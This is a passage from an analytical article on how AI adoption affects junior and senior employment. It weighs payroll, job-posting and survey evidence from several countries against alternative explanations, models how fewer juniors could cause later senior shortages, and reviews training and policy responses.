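Chandar is an author of both the 41-country paper and the best-known exposure study, so the two don't come from independent teams, although their data are separate. The August 2026 revision of the American study follows a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into fifths by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three:

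0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

The 19% figure is a gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%.

Many people know the study for an earlier figure, a 16% relative decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported it in the November 2025 version, but they calculated it differently.

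| Version | Data end | Gap after adjusting for changes at each firm | Simple gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% (calculated later) |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Not given |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 7% in the most exposed fifth, 11% in the next | 19% |

The adjusted figures compare young staff who are more exposed to AI with less exposed young staff at the same firm, much as Bagnoli and colleagues did for the United States and Europe. The headline number rose from 16% to 19% partly because the researchers switched measures. On the simple measure, the gap widened from 15% to 19% in eleven months.

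The adjusted estimate is weaker in the 2026 revision. The researchers matched ADP's job codes to exposure scores more accurately. About 30% of records lacked a job title, and the researchers filled in many of the missing occupations from the same worker's other records. These changes made little difference to the simple pattern. But when they applied the first version's rules for selecting firms to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth was less than half its original size and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth held up. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

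The adjusted figures are more comparable to the 41-country study than the 19% is, because they also describe how the mix of staff changes inside firms.

The gap is also much larger among ADP's clients than in the United States as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration. Multinationals' foreign offices presumably have more in common with banks and consultancies than with schools and hospitals, so this discrepancy matters less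 for the 41-country result than for claims about all young Americans.

The payroll data, which group workers by age rather than rank, offer only limited support for the growth in senior jobs. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, roughly in line with the rest. There is some sign of extra growth where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to complement their own work. In occupations with one standard deviation more of this use, employment grew by an extra 2.4 percentage points among people aged 41 to 49 and about 1.5 points among those aged 50 and over.

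ADP's records don't identify firms by name, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell which firms use AI. As a rough substitute, they grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the labor force. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This is consistent with adoption causing the decline, but states that use Claude heavily probably also have more technology firms.

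### Britain and Germany

The highly exposed British firms in Klein Teeselink's 2025 study cut junior jobs and also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post any vacancy, according to King's College London. Across the economy, postings for highly exposed occupations fell by 23.4%, and their advertised pay fell by 6.3%. Employment at high-paying firms fell by 9.6%.

Average pay at the exposed firms nevertheless rose by more than £1,300, because juniors made up a smaller share of the staff. If a firm has five people on £30,000 and five on £50,000, losing one lower-paid employee raises the average from £40,000 to about £41,100 without anyone getting a raise. Average pay therefore doesn't show whether a firm values its senior staff more than before.

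The British firms shrank, while adopters' affiliates in the 41-country study seem to have grown slightly. One possible reason is that exposed British firms were limiting hiring before they had automated anything. Klein Teeselink told Singh that his British results could reflect uncertainty, since a firm that doesn't know whether it will need people in a few years may stop hiring now. If firms without AI also held off hiring in other countries, the control affiliates in the 41-country study would have lost juniors too. The 3% fall at adopters would then understate AI's total effect on junior jobs, as in the last row of the first table.

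Evidence from Germany is similar for young people. *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), from the ifo Institut, an economic research institute in Munich, compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. Employment of young people starting their careers is falling in occupations highly exposed to AI, while overall employment is stable. Clemens Fuest, ifo's president, says there is no sign so far of broad job losses from AI. Ketheeswaran's *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (2026), an article for the German employment research institute IAB, is more reassuring. It reports no general decline in employment, and a negative effect on younger people that is growing but still small compared with the effect of the business cycle.

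Neither German source includes data on workers' rank or on AI adoption. They support the idea that AI reduces openings for beginners, but they can't show whether firms that use AI want more senior staff.

### Job postings by seniority

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a shift toward senior staff. It uses more than 238 million American job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, postings peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Junior and senior postings then fell roughly in parallel, and the junior decline leveled off sooner. If AI had led employers in general to prefer experienced people, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet both work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in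 a reassuring answer, but that interest doesn't account for the pattern in the postings.

They also argue that a general hiring slowdown can look like a problem specific to the young. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year with no hiring or layoffs would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. Older groups would stay the same size, because they would gain as many people from the group below as they lost to the next.

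The same thing happens with rank, except that people leave the junior group by being promoted rather than by getting older. An office that stops hiring but keeps promoting people can end the year with fewer juniors and more seniors, even if its managers haven't changed their view of either group. But a hiring freeze can't explain growth in total staff, and it would affect the 41-country comparison only if adopters froze hiring more than the control companies did.

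Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the aging explanation and found that people were aging out of the youngest group at much the same rate as before. A similar gap also appeared among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they adjust for changes at each firm. They accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. A later start is also more plausible because companies needed time to adopt AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for organizations, only in August 2023.

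The parallel fall in postings is therefore strong evidence against an AI effect in 2022 and weaker evidence against one in 2024 or 2025. It is also compatible with a real shift at firms that adopted AI. If those firms placed a fifth of all junior postings and cut them by 20%, the national total would fall by only 4%, which is easy to miss on a chart. And if senior employment grew because firms promoted more people or kept them longer, the growth would not appear in postings data.

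Another study of American postings calls into question the practice of giving each occupation a fixed exposure score. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, had a language model read the tasks in about 9.4 million postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge how many of them AI could speed up substantially. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. They split the change into three parts:

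change in average exposure = reallocation + redesign + interaction

Firms can lower the average exposure of their postings by advertising fewer of the exposed jobs (reallocation) or by advertising the same jobs with fewer exposed tasks (redesign). Suppose half of all postings are for analysts, whose tasks are 60% exposed, and half are for nurses, whose tasks are 20% exposed. Average exposure is 40%. If analysts later make up only 40% of postings and their tasks are 50% exposed, the average falls to 32%. Reallocation accounts for −4 points of the change and redesign for −5. The interaction adds back 1 point, because the redesign affects fewer postings than it would have if analysts still made up half.

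In the American data, reallocation accounted for 52% of the decline from the third quarter of 2023 onward, redesign for about 39% and the interaction for the rest. Junior jobs changed in all three ways. Fixed scores would not capture any of the redesign, because an analyst's job would keep its old score after the employer removed the drafting and summarizing. The percentages describe how postings changed but don't show that AI caused the change, and average exposure had already peaked before ChatGPT came out.

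The results for senior jobs are harder to reconcile with the 41-country paper. Reallocation accounted for 71% of the decline among senior postings, so American employers were moving senior recruitment away from exposed work. Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that senior employment at adopters shifted toward exposed occupations. Both can be true, because the first result covers openings at all employers and the second covers people employed at adopters' affiliates. Chandar and Klein Teeselink could check this with their own data by testing whether adopters' senior postings also shifted toward exposed occupations.

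### A weak market for everyone starting out

Total employment shows little sign of damage from AI. In the ADP sample, it rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Young people have done worse than others, but the gap extends well beyond the jobs AI can do. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults at all levels of education than for other workers.

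The St. Louis Fed describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which firms keep their staff but create few openings. Young adults depend on new openings, so a slowdown affects them first. The bank's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) shows that their employment rate has fallen relative to that of prime-age workers since April 2023. *The Weakest Link* describes a similar pattern in Canada, where weak hiring accounts for more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment and layoffs have stayed fairly low.

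German employers rarely cite AI as a reason for not hiring beginners. In the ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), 29% of the personnel managers surveyed said they were currently hiring no one straight from education or training. Only 4% of that group gave AI and automation as a reason, which is just over 1% of all the managers. The question doesn't cover firms that hire fewer beginners than before but still hire some. A manager whose budget has shrunk may also not know whether AI was a reason for the cut.

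The St. Louis Fed offers an explanation other than the business cycle. Its *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment rate in the bank's region to what it calls "AI job demand". The share of young people there with a job still rose, because of changes in how many were looking for work.

The 41-country design rules out most of this explanation, because an adopter's office and its control office recruit in the same market. Adopters may still employ a larger share of their juniors in work where the slump is deepest. Matching affiliates by occupation as well as industry would largely address that.

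### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet consider this the main reason for the downturn in jobs exposed to AI. They regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive to borrowing costs, and these industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They add that job postings for exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

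Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using estimates of how employment in each occupation had responded to earlier changes in interest rates. They found that exposed occupations are less sensitive to rates on average, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little exposure to AI. After they adjusted for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was still 18 points for young workers. But the estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may understate the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work, which neither side has measured directly.

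The later data are more persuasive because the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked and while they were falling. Interest rates may well explain much of the drop in 2022 and 2023, but they are a poor explanation for the widening since then.

The 41-country design greatly reduces this problem but does not remove it. Local interest rates affect the affiliates of adopters and non-adopters alike, but a multinational may also borrow at headquarters, and adopters could have more debt or depend more on investors. Even then, expensive credit would be an odd reason for them to add senior staff. Japan would be a useful test, because its central bank did not start raising rates until March 2024. If juniors at adopters' affiliates there lost ground in 2023 as they did elsewhere, local interest rates can't be the reason.

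### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, when much of their work could continue from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, back to 2018. It rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The pandemic gain was gone by about November 2022. The further fall of about 17 points took young workers' relative employment well below its level before the pandemic, which the end of a boom wouldn't explain.

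The 41-country data start in January 2021, so they have no pre-pandemic baseline. Comparing affiliates in the same country and industry removes the effect of a hiring boom they all shared. But Raymond and Dillon found that the companies that later bought GitHub Copilot had hired especially heavily in 2021, and a boom concentrated among later adopters could produce both the junior and senior results in the 41-country study.

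Suppose two offices each have 30 juniors and 70 seniors at the start of 2021. One, which later adopts AI, hires five extra graduates that year, while the other doesn't change. By 2025 the adopter has promoted those five and returned to its usual level of hiring, so it has 30 juniors and 75 seniors. Compared with 2022, it has 14% fewer juniors and 7% more seniors, even though AI caused neither change.

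The design therefore weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The boom in the example would be visible before adoption as a rise in the number of juniors relative to the control office. A flat junior share alone would be weaker evidence against a boom, because the share also stays flat when a company rapidly expands its junior and senior staff at the same rate. The researchers could also drop the companies that grew fastest in 2021 and see how much of the senior growth remains.

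### Offshoring and remote work

Work that people can do on a computer is exposed to AI and also easy to move abroad, so some of the decline in junior jobs in rich countries could be offshoring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at occupations that people can't easily do from home, including bank tellers and receptionists, and still found slower employment growth for young workers in the more exposed ones. Offshoring is unlikely to explain much of that difference.

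The 41-country study leaves more doubt about offshoring than about the other explanations. The problem is reduced because the sample includes countries that receive offshored work as well as those that lose it, and because companies without AI can offshore too. But a company trying to cut costs may buy AI and hand its bookkeeping to an outside contractor in the same year. Even a count of staff across the whole corporate group would miss the contractor's juniors, because the group doesn't employ them.

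Remote work may matter even when jobs stay in the same country, because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis on the ADP records and found that the link remained, while remote work had no clear negative effect of its own. After accounting for remote work, they found that the junior share of new hires in 2025 was about 1.5 percentage points lower, relative to 2019, for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure.

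The 41-country design removes the effect of remote work only if adopters' affiliates and control affiliates have similar remote-work policies, which is worth checking because the two American analyses disagree. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles, which are probably also the source of the 41-country records. They defined juniors by rank, as Chandar and Klein Teeselink do, while the ADP analysis defined them by age. It won't be clear whether the disagreement comes from the profiles or from the definition of "junior" until someone applies both definitions to the same people.

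## Working out what fewer junior jobs mean for careers and training

Most senior lawyers, programmers and accountants started out as junior ones. If firms that adopt AI want more senior staff but employ fewer juniors, they may eventually run short of people to promote. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) call entry-level tasks "the curriculum" that prepares people for later jobs. In their example, lawyers can advise clients only after years of reviewing contracts and researching precedents. A law firm that uses AI to review contracts saves money on routine work, but also loses unbudgeted training for its junior lawyers.

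### How many juniors it takes to supply the seniors

If a firm fills senior jobs only by promotion and its staff numbers are steady, the juniors it promotes each year must equal the seniors who leave. Therefore:

seniors = juniors × promotion rate ÷ senior exit rate

A hypothetical firm has 400 juniors and 800 seniors. Each year it promotes 20% of its juniors and loses 10% of its seniors, so 80 promotions replace 80 departures. If its workforce changed as Business Standard reports for AI adopters, with 3% fewer juniors and 6.7% more seniors, it would have 388 juniors and 854 seniors. At the same rates, about 85 seniors would leave each year, but only 78 juniors would be promoted to replace them.

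| Way to keep 854 seniors | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promote juniors faster | 20% a year | 22% a year |
| Lose fewer seniors | 10% a year | 9.1% a year |
| Hire seniors from outside | None | About 8 a year |

The promotion rate has to rise by 10%, because 6.7% more promotions must come from 3% fewer juniors (1.067 ÷ 0.97 = 1.10). The average junior would then move up after about four and a half years instead of five, which most firms could probably manage. If junior employment didn't fall, which the published figures don't rule out, the promotion rate would need to rise by only 6.7%.

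The American firms adopting AI that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied face almost the same pressure. They had up to 9% fewer juniors and no change in the trend of senior employment, which also raises the ratio of seniors to juniors by up to about 10% (1 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.10). At these firms the pressure comes from having fewer candidates for the same senior jobs, while in the 41-country figures it comes mostly from having more senior jobs to fill.

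A firm that changed nothing wouldn't notice a problem for years. With 78 promotions a year, the invented firm's seniors would fall from 854 to about 822 after five years and 803 after ten, and eventually approach 776. The firm would have fewer seniors than before it adopted AI after about 11 years. Gan points out that any model in which the supply of seniors depends on earlier junior hiring predicts a delayed decline like this. The growth in senior employment up to March 2026 is therefore no evidence that the supply won't fall later.

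The number of juniors on the staff is also an imperfect guide to how many people a firm is training. If the firm eventually promotes every junior:

juniors = junior hires per year × years spent as a junior

The original firm hires 80 people a year and promotes them after five years. Suppose it starts hiring 85 a year and promoting them after about four and a half. It then has roughly 388 juniors, fewer than before even though it hires more people each year, and can sustain 854 seniors. If it instead hires 78 a year and still promotes them after five years, it also has roughly 388 juniors but can sustain only 776 seniors.

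Data on junior hiring and time to promotion would show which of these is happening at firms that adopt AI. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's American sample, adopters cut junior hiring by about a quarter. If that lasted, they would train far fewer people than the fall in their junior staff suggests.

### Why one firm can poach and a whole economy can't

Suppose ten firms like this one make up an entire industry. If only one adopts AI, it can hire its eight missing seniors each year from the other nine, which together employ 7,200. If all ten adopt AI and cut junior hiring, each is missing eight and none has any to spare. Offering higher salaries mostly moves the same people between firms. A country can bring in experienced workers from abroad, persuade some seniors to retire later or retrain people from related occupations, but otherwise it has only the seniors that its firms trained years earlier.

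The multinationals in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* can also transfer senior staff from headquarters or another country to ease a shortage at one affiliate. But training too few people in one country may then leave another short of senior staff.

Poaching weakens the incentive to train juniors. Suppose training a junior costs a firm $60,000 more than the junior's work is worth, and a trained senior brings $100,000 in profit to whichever firm employs them. If half of the people a firm trains leave for competitors, the firm can expect to get back only $50,000 per trainee, so it won't train anyone, even though each trainee would make the industry $40,000 better off. Fortune (2026) similarly notes that one company's choice to automate an entry-level role will eventually affect the rest of its industry.

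The classic answer, from the economist Gary Becker, is that trainees can pay for their training by accepting lower wages. In the example, training would be worthwhile for the firm if the trainee gave up a little over $10,000 in pay. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a situation in which this bargain fails. As Afrouzi and colleagues summarize it, experts pass on knowledge by working with novices, but novices' pay can't fall below a minimum, and they can't borrow to make up the difference. Firms then automate more entry-level work than is good for society, even where training would have benefited the expert and novice jointly.

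### How an economy could stop producing experts

Afrouzi and colleagues identify a problem that would remain even if trainees could work for very little pay. No single firm considers how its decision about automation affects learning across the industry, and one worker's offer to accept less pay is too small to change that decision. This assumes that each firm is tiny. A bank that trains a large part of a small country's accountants would have more reason to consider the effect on learning.

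In their model, people start as workers, gain skill through the tasks they do and choose when to become managers. They learn at a speed proportional to the number of tasks that workers still do:

tasks left to learn from = all tasks in the occupation − tasks done by AI

AI changes both numbers on the right. It takes over existing tasks but also helps managers create new ones, for instance by developing new products. Suppose an occupation has 100 tasks and AI takes over 20. If managers use AI to add 10 new tasks, workers have 90 and learn 10% more slowly. If managers add 30, workers have 110 and learn 10% faster. Faster learning produces more skilled managers, who can sustain still more new tasks, so early gains and early losses both tend to compound.

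In the April 2026 version of the model, economies where learning on the job matters enough can settle into either of two states with the same technology. Firms automate relatively little in the high-learning state, where cheaper AI speeds up learning, and a lot in the low-learning state, where cheaper AI slows learning further. AI may eventually do all the entry-level work, so that nobody learns on the job, an outcome Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap". Wages are higher in the low-learning state, which gives firms more reason to replace workers. Firms earn about the same profits in both states, and workers bear nearly all of the loss from ending up in the low-learning one.

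The model shows that a trap is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. The 41-country results fit part of the optimistic case, since senior jobs grew in exposed occupations, as one would expect if AI made experienced people more useful. But the optimistic case also depends on those people creating work for beginners, and there is no sign of that in the junior figures so far.

The model also leaves out learning by instruction. Losing the old tasks matters less if juniors can learn from a good course or from checking AI's drafts. But Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI picked up fewer of the skills they would need to advance, so the juniors whom firms still hire may also learn less than their predecessors did.

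### Automation further up the ladder

A shortage of experienced people could lead to more automation. In *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, Gaur (2026) models a labor market in which young people choose a first occupation partly for what it will teach them. A financial analyst, for example, picks up skills that a financial manager needs. Gaur uses career moves in a large set of LinkedIn profiles, supplied by Revelio Labs, to estimate how experience in one occupation prepares people for another.

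When AI automates one occupation in the model, firms may also automate more of the occupations above it. This is likely because having fewer analysts today, for example, means fewer potential managers later. Managers then become more expensive, so firms have more to gain from software that does part of a manager's job. A job that AI can't yet do much of may therefore be less safe than it looks if most people reach it through one that is more exposed to AI.

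Young people can also respond by starting their careers in different jobs. Suppose an industry needs 100 new financial managers a year, of whom 60 come from analyst jobs and 40 from auditing. If AI halves the number coming from analyst jobs, the industry is 30 managers short. If more young people then choose auditing and it supplies 60 managers instead of 40, the shortage shrinks to 10. Gaur finds that such changes in first jobs matter a good deal in the long run, because they reduce the effect of automation on relative wages and spread the gains more evenly among workers with different skills.

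This adjustment counters the most pessimistic versions of the career-ladder argument, but it helps newcomers, who can still choose auditing over analysis, more than analysts who have already spent years in the job. It also requires another entry-level occupation that teaches similar skills and has room for more people, so it wouldn't help if AI reduced openings for analysts and auditors at the same time. Because Gaur calibrates it to past career moves, the model could miss new routes that firms create and old ones that stop working.

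### A training experiment with Swiss firms

A firm may train fewer people because it will need fewer specialists, or because it no longer wants to train the specialists it needs. Only the second reason leads to a shortage of specialists. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) tried to distinguish between the two through an experiment with recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms, covering over 100 occupations.

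The researchers gave recruiters vignettes, short descriptions of a hypothetical situation, that varied what share of an occupation's tasks the firm could expect to automate and how soon. Recruiters then indicated how many training positions their firm would offer. Because the researchers controlled these details, differences in the answers should reflect them rather than other factors, such as whether a firm is struggling, which can affect both automation and training.

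Recruiters planned larger cuts the more tasks automation would cover and the sooner it would come. The cuts were markedly larger at big firms and in occupations that are routine or exposed to AI. *The Effect of Automation on Firm-Based Training* (Gschwendet, Schilter and Wolter, 2024), an earlier registration of what appears to be the same experiment, predicted the results for timing and task share. This makes it less likely that the researchers found those patterns by searching through the data.

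Gschwendt and Schilter call it "erosion of the training pipeline" when firms cut training for specialists they still need. Suppose a firm expects to need 10% fewer specialists and cuts its training places by 14%. Ten of those 14 percentage points match its lower needs, and the other 4, or 29% of the cut, are erosion. On average, erosion accounted for less than a third of the reduction in the experiment. Most of the planned cuts would therefore not leave firms short of specialists, though they would still mean fewer places for school leavers.

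The share due to erosion was substantially higher when AI took over a large part of an occupation, and in routine or AI-exposed occupations. Multinationals' offices probably have many such jobs. The firms in the 41-country study also seem to want more senior people, so a lower need for specialists is a less obvious reason for any cuts in their junior hiring. The Swiss average may therefore understate erosion at such firms.

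The experiment measures only what recruiters say they would do in a hypothetical case, and they don't have to live with the result. Switzerland is also unusual because many firms there train apprentices under a well-established national system. Firms elsewhere may find it easier to stop training, since they have less invested in it. Between 2019 and 2023, German workplaces that already trained apprentices tended to take on more of them after adopting AI. This shows that cuts to training aren't inevitable, though most of that period came before ChatGPT.

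### What employers report

Surveys of employers differ widely on how much AI has already affected entry-level work. The Work Foundation, a research institute at Lancaster University, describes one such survey in *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*. The polling company Survation surveyed 1,001 senior business leaders in Britain in May 2026.

| Share of employers | All | Small (under 50 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
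| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut entry-level jobs for 16- to 24-year-olds in the past year | 36% | 24% | 46% |
| Invested in AI or automation that reduced entry-level roles | 43% | 24% | 60% |

More employers said AI or automation had reduced entry-level roles than reported cutting such jobs in the past year. The first group may be including cuts from earlier years, roles that firms never created, or the effects of technology other than generative AI, such as self-service checkouts. The survey counts employers, not jobs, so a supermarket chain that dropped one trainee post counts the same as a bank that closed its graduate program.

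In the Open University's *Business Barometer 2026*, as reported by Learning News, 19% of employers had reduced recruitment into early-career roles, and 42% of those gave AI and automation as a factor. That is about 8% of all employers surveyed, compared with 43% in the Work Foundation's survey. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference, because the Open University's figure covers only employers that had reduced recruitment, while the Work Foundation's also includes some that reported no cuts in the past year. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many jobs AI has removed.

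Both surveys show a mismatch between what employers want and what they do. In the Open University's survey, 57% of employers reported skills shortages, and 42% expected them to get worse over the next five years. In the Work Foundation's survey, 76% accepted that employers should do more to help young people into work. Yet the Work Foundation's *First steps* reports that 62% prioritize prior work experience when recruiting for entry-level jobs. Asking for experience may be sensible for each employer, but some employers have to hire people without it so that they can gain it.

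People starting their careers in Britain are struggling for reasons besides AI. The Work Foundation found that average weekly vacancies open to people with no work history fell by 49% between 2016–17 and 2025–26, a period that began years before ChatGPT was released.

Where firms still hire beginners, the jobs seem to be changing. In a 2026 survey by America's National Association of Colleges and Employers, more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, almost three times the share in the fall of 2025 (cited in Greathouse, 2026, *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*). In India, the founder of the recruitment business TalentiFi-X told the broadcaster NDTV that new recruits must be able to supervise AI and catch its errors. An executive at the software company Mastek told NDTV that firms may have to redesign entry-level jobs around problem-solving and judgment.

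*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a possible redesigned career in outsourced customer service. Someone would start as a first-level voice agent, move on to difficult cases, then evaluate quality, design AI's conversations and finally supervise operations. Juniors would learn by supervising and correcting AI's output instead of handling routine calls themselves. The paper offers this path only as an illustration and leaves open whether firms will pay for anything like it or just hire fewer juniors and hope to find seniors elsewhere.

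### What firms could do

Faster promotion is the cheapest response, and the arithmetic above suggests that a modest change could be enough. The case for it is strongest if AI helps juniors learn sooner. Some experiments found large gains for novices, but these might show only that novices do tasks better with AI, not that they learn to do them, and Shen and Tamkin's result is evidence against faster learning. A firm that promotes people after four and a half years because it needs more seniors may fill those roles with less experienced people. It could check for problems by comparing the error rates of people it promoted early with those of earlier cohorts.

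Firms could redesign junior jobs around checking AI's work, which they need done anyway. Beginners would also see many more examples, since a trainee might review 30 draft contracts in a week but write only three. But people usually learn to spot mistakes by making some. A trainee who has never written a contract may approve a bad one, so a senior has to check it again. Firms could have juniors do some of the work without AI first, but they would be paying for slower work, and competitors that skip this training could still hire the people they train.

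### What universities and apprenticeships could add

Universities could include more work placements in their degrees, which would give graduates some of the experience that employers ask for. This doesn't require anyone to predict which jobs AI will change. But employers have to provide the placements, and some are cutting junior roles. In the Work Foundation's survey, 59% of employers offered placements, apprenticeships, internships or work experience, so there is room for more, though probably less room at small firms. If the number of junior jobs stays the same, placements also partly change who gets those jobs without increasing how many people do.

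Employers now ask for AI skills in job advertisements, and teaching those skills would help meet that demand. But the demand grew quickly, so a course designed around today's tools may be out of date by graduation. Greathouse doubts that technical familiarity will be enough and wants people to be able to move between functions and gain new credentials throughout their careers. This fits Gaur's finding that flexibility in career choice softens the effects of automation. Such flexibility is less helpful to employers who need someone with ten years of experience in one field.

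Apprenticeships combine a job with training. Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank, argues that they include the work experience that university students have to find for themselves. Companies also help decide what apprentices learn, so the content can change fairly quickly. Switzerland has recently added apprenticeships for solar installers and digital business developers.

Apprenticeships are limited by firms' willingness to offer them, and the Swiss experiment suggests that many firms would offer fewer places as they automate. Avenir Suisse itself warns that AI could automate much of the work in the commercial apprenticeship, Switzerland's most popular. A country without an apprenticeship system would also need years to build one. Expanding apprenticeships makes most sense in occupations where firms will still need specialists but have started to neglect training them.

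### What governments could do

The case for subsidizing training is that the firm that pays for it doesn't get all the benefits. The main objection is that the subsidy also pays for jobs that would have existed anyway. Suppose a firm would hire 100 juniors without help, and a subsidy of $10,000 per junior leads it to hire 110. The government spends $1.1 million to create ten jobs, or $110,000 per job. Paying only for hires above last year's number would cut that to $10,000, but it would reward firms that had just made deep cuts and do nothing for those that had kept hiring.

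Subsidies could also train people for work that is disappearing. If the Swiss result holds elsewhere, most cuts in training reflect a lower need for specialists, and paying firms to reverse all of them would produce more specialists than firms need. A government would do better to subsidize training in occupations where senior employment is holding up while junior hiring falls. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* likewise favors targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping ones, on the grounds that AI's effects will be uneven.

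Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits firms make from automating tasks and subsidizing, at the same rate, spending that keeps creating new tasks. They oppose a general tax on AI because it would also discourage the uses that make work for beginners. Their reasoning is sound within their model, but a tax office would struggle to apply the proposal because a law firm might use the same AI subscription to replace a trainee's drafting and to help a partner develop a new service. The right tax rate also depends on how far the value of learning to society exceeds its value to the people and firms involved, which is very hard to measure.

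Britain has chosen to pay for jobs directly. Its expanded Jobs Guarantee offers six months of fully subsidized work, at 25 hours a week, to people aged 18 to 24 who have been looking for work for 18 months on Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit. The government expects to support more than 90,000 people over three years, while more than a million people aged 16 to 24 are not in work, education or training. The program may help people whom employers would otherwise ignore. But it is poorly suited to replacing junior professional jobs, because six months is a short time to learn a profession and graduates who have only recently started looking for work don't qualify. The Work Foundation wants the jobs to offer training and progression, and to add to existing jobs instead of replacing them.

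The case for waiting for better evidence is stronger than its critics usually allow. The estimated fall in junior employment is small and may not be distinguishable from zero, and much of the weakness in hiring has other causes. A government that acted now could easily subsidize the wrong occupations, and it might also discourage firms from adopting AI in ways that create senior jobs.

SCSP's *Preliminary Findings* (2026), from an American technology policy group, takes the opposite view, that policymakers shouldn't wait for certainty. The long delay before a shortage of senior workers appears is a reason to act early. In the example of the firm with 800 seniors, the senior count stayed above its original level for 11 years, and a firm that only then hired more juniors would wait another five years before it could promote them. But the same delay gives governments time to find out whether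 junior hiring is falling before they commit to an expensive program, provided they start measuring it soon.

The United States lacks detailed, timely and impartial data on how AI affects workers and firms, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). Collecting better data would cost little compared with a national subsidy. The most useful figures would be how many people each firm hires into junior jobs, how long they take to be promoted, and whether new seniors come from inside the firm or from a competitor, with separate figures for firms that use AI and firms that don't. Pay for people with five to ten years' experience would also give early warning, since it should start rising in the affected occupations well before the number of seniors falls.
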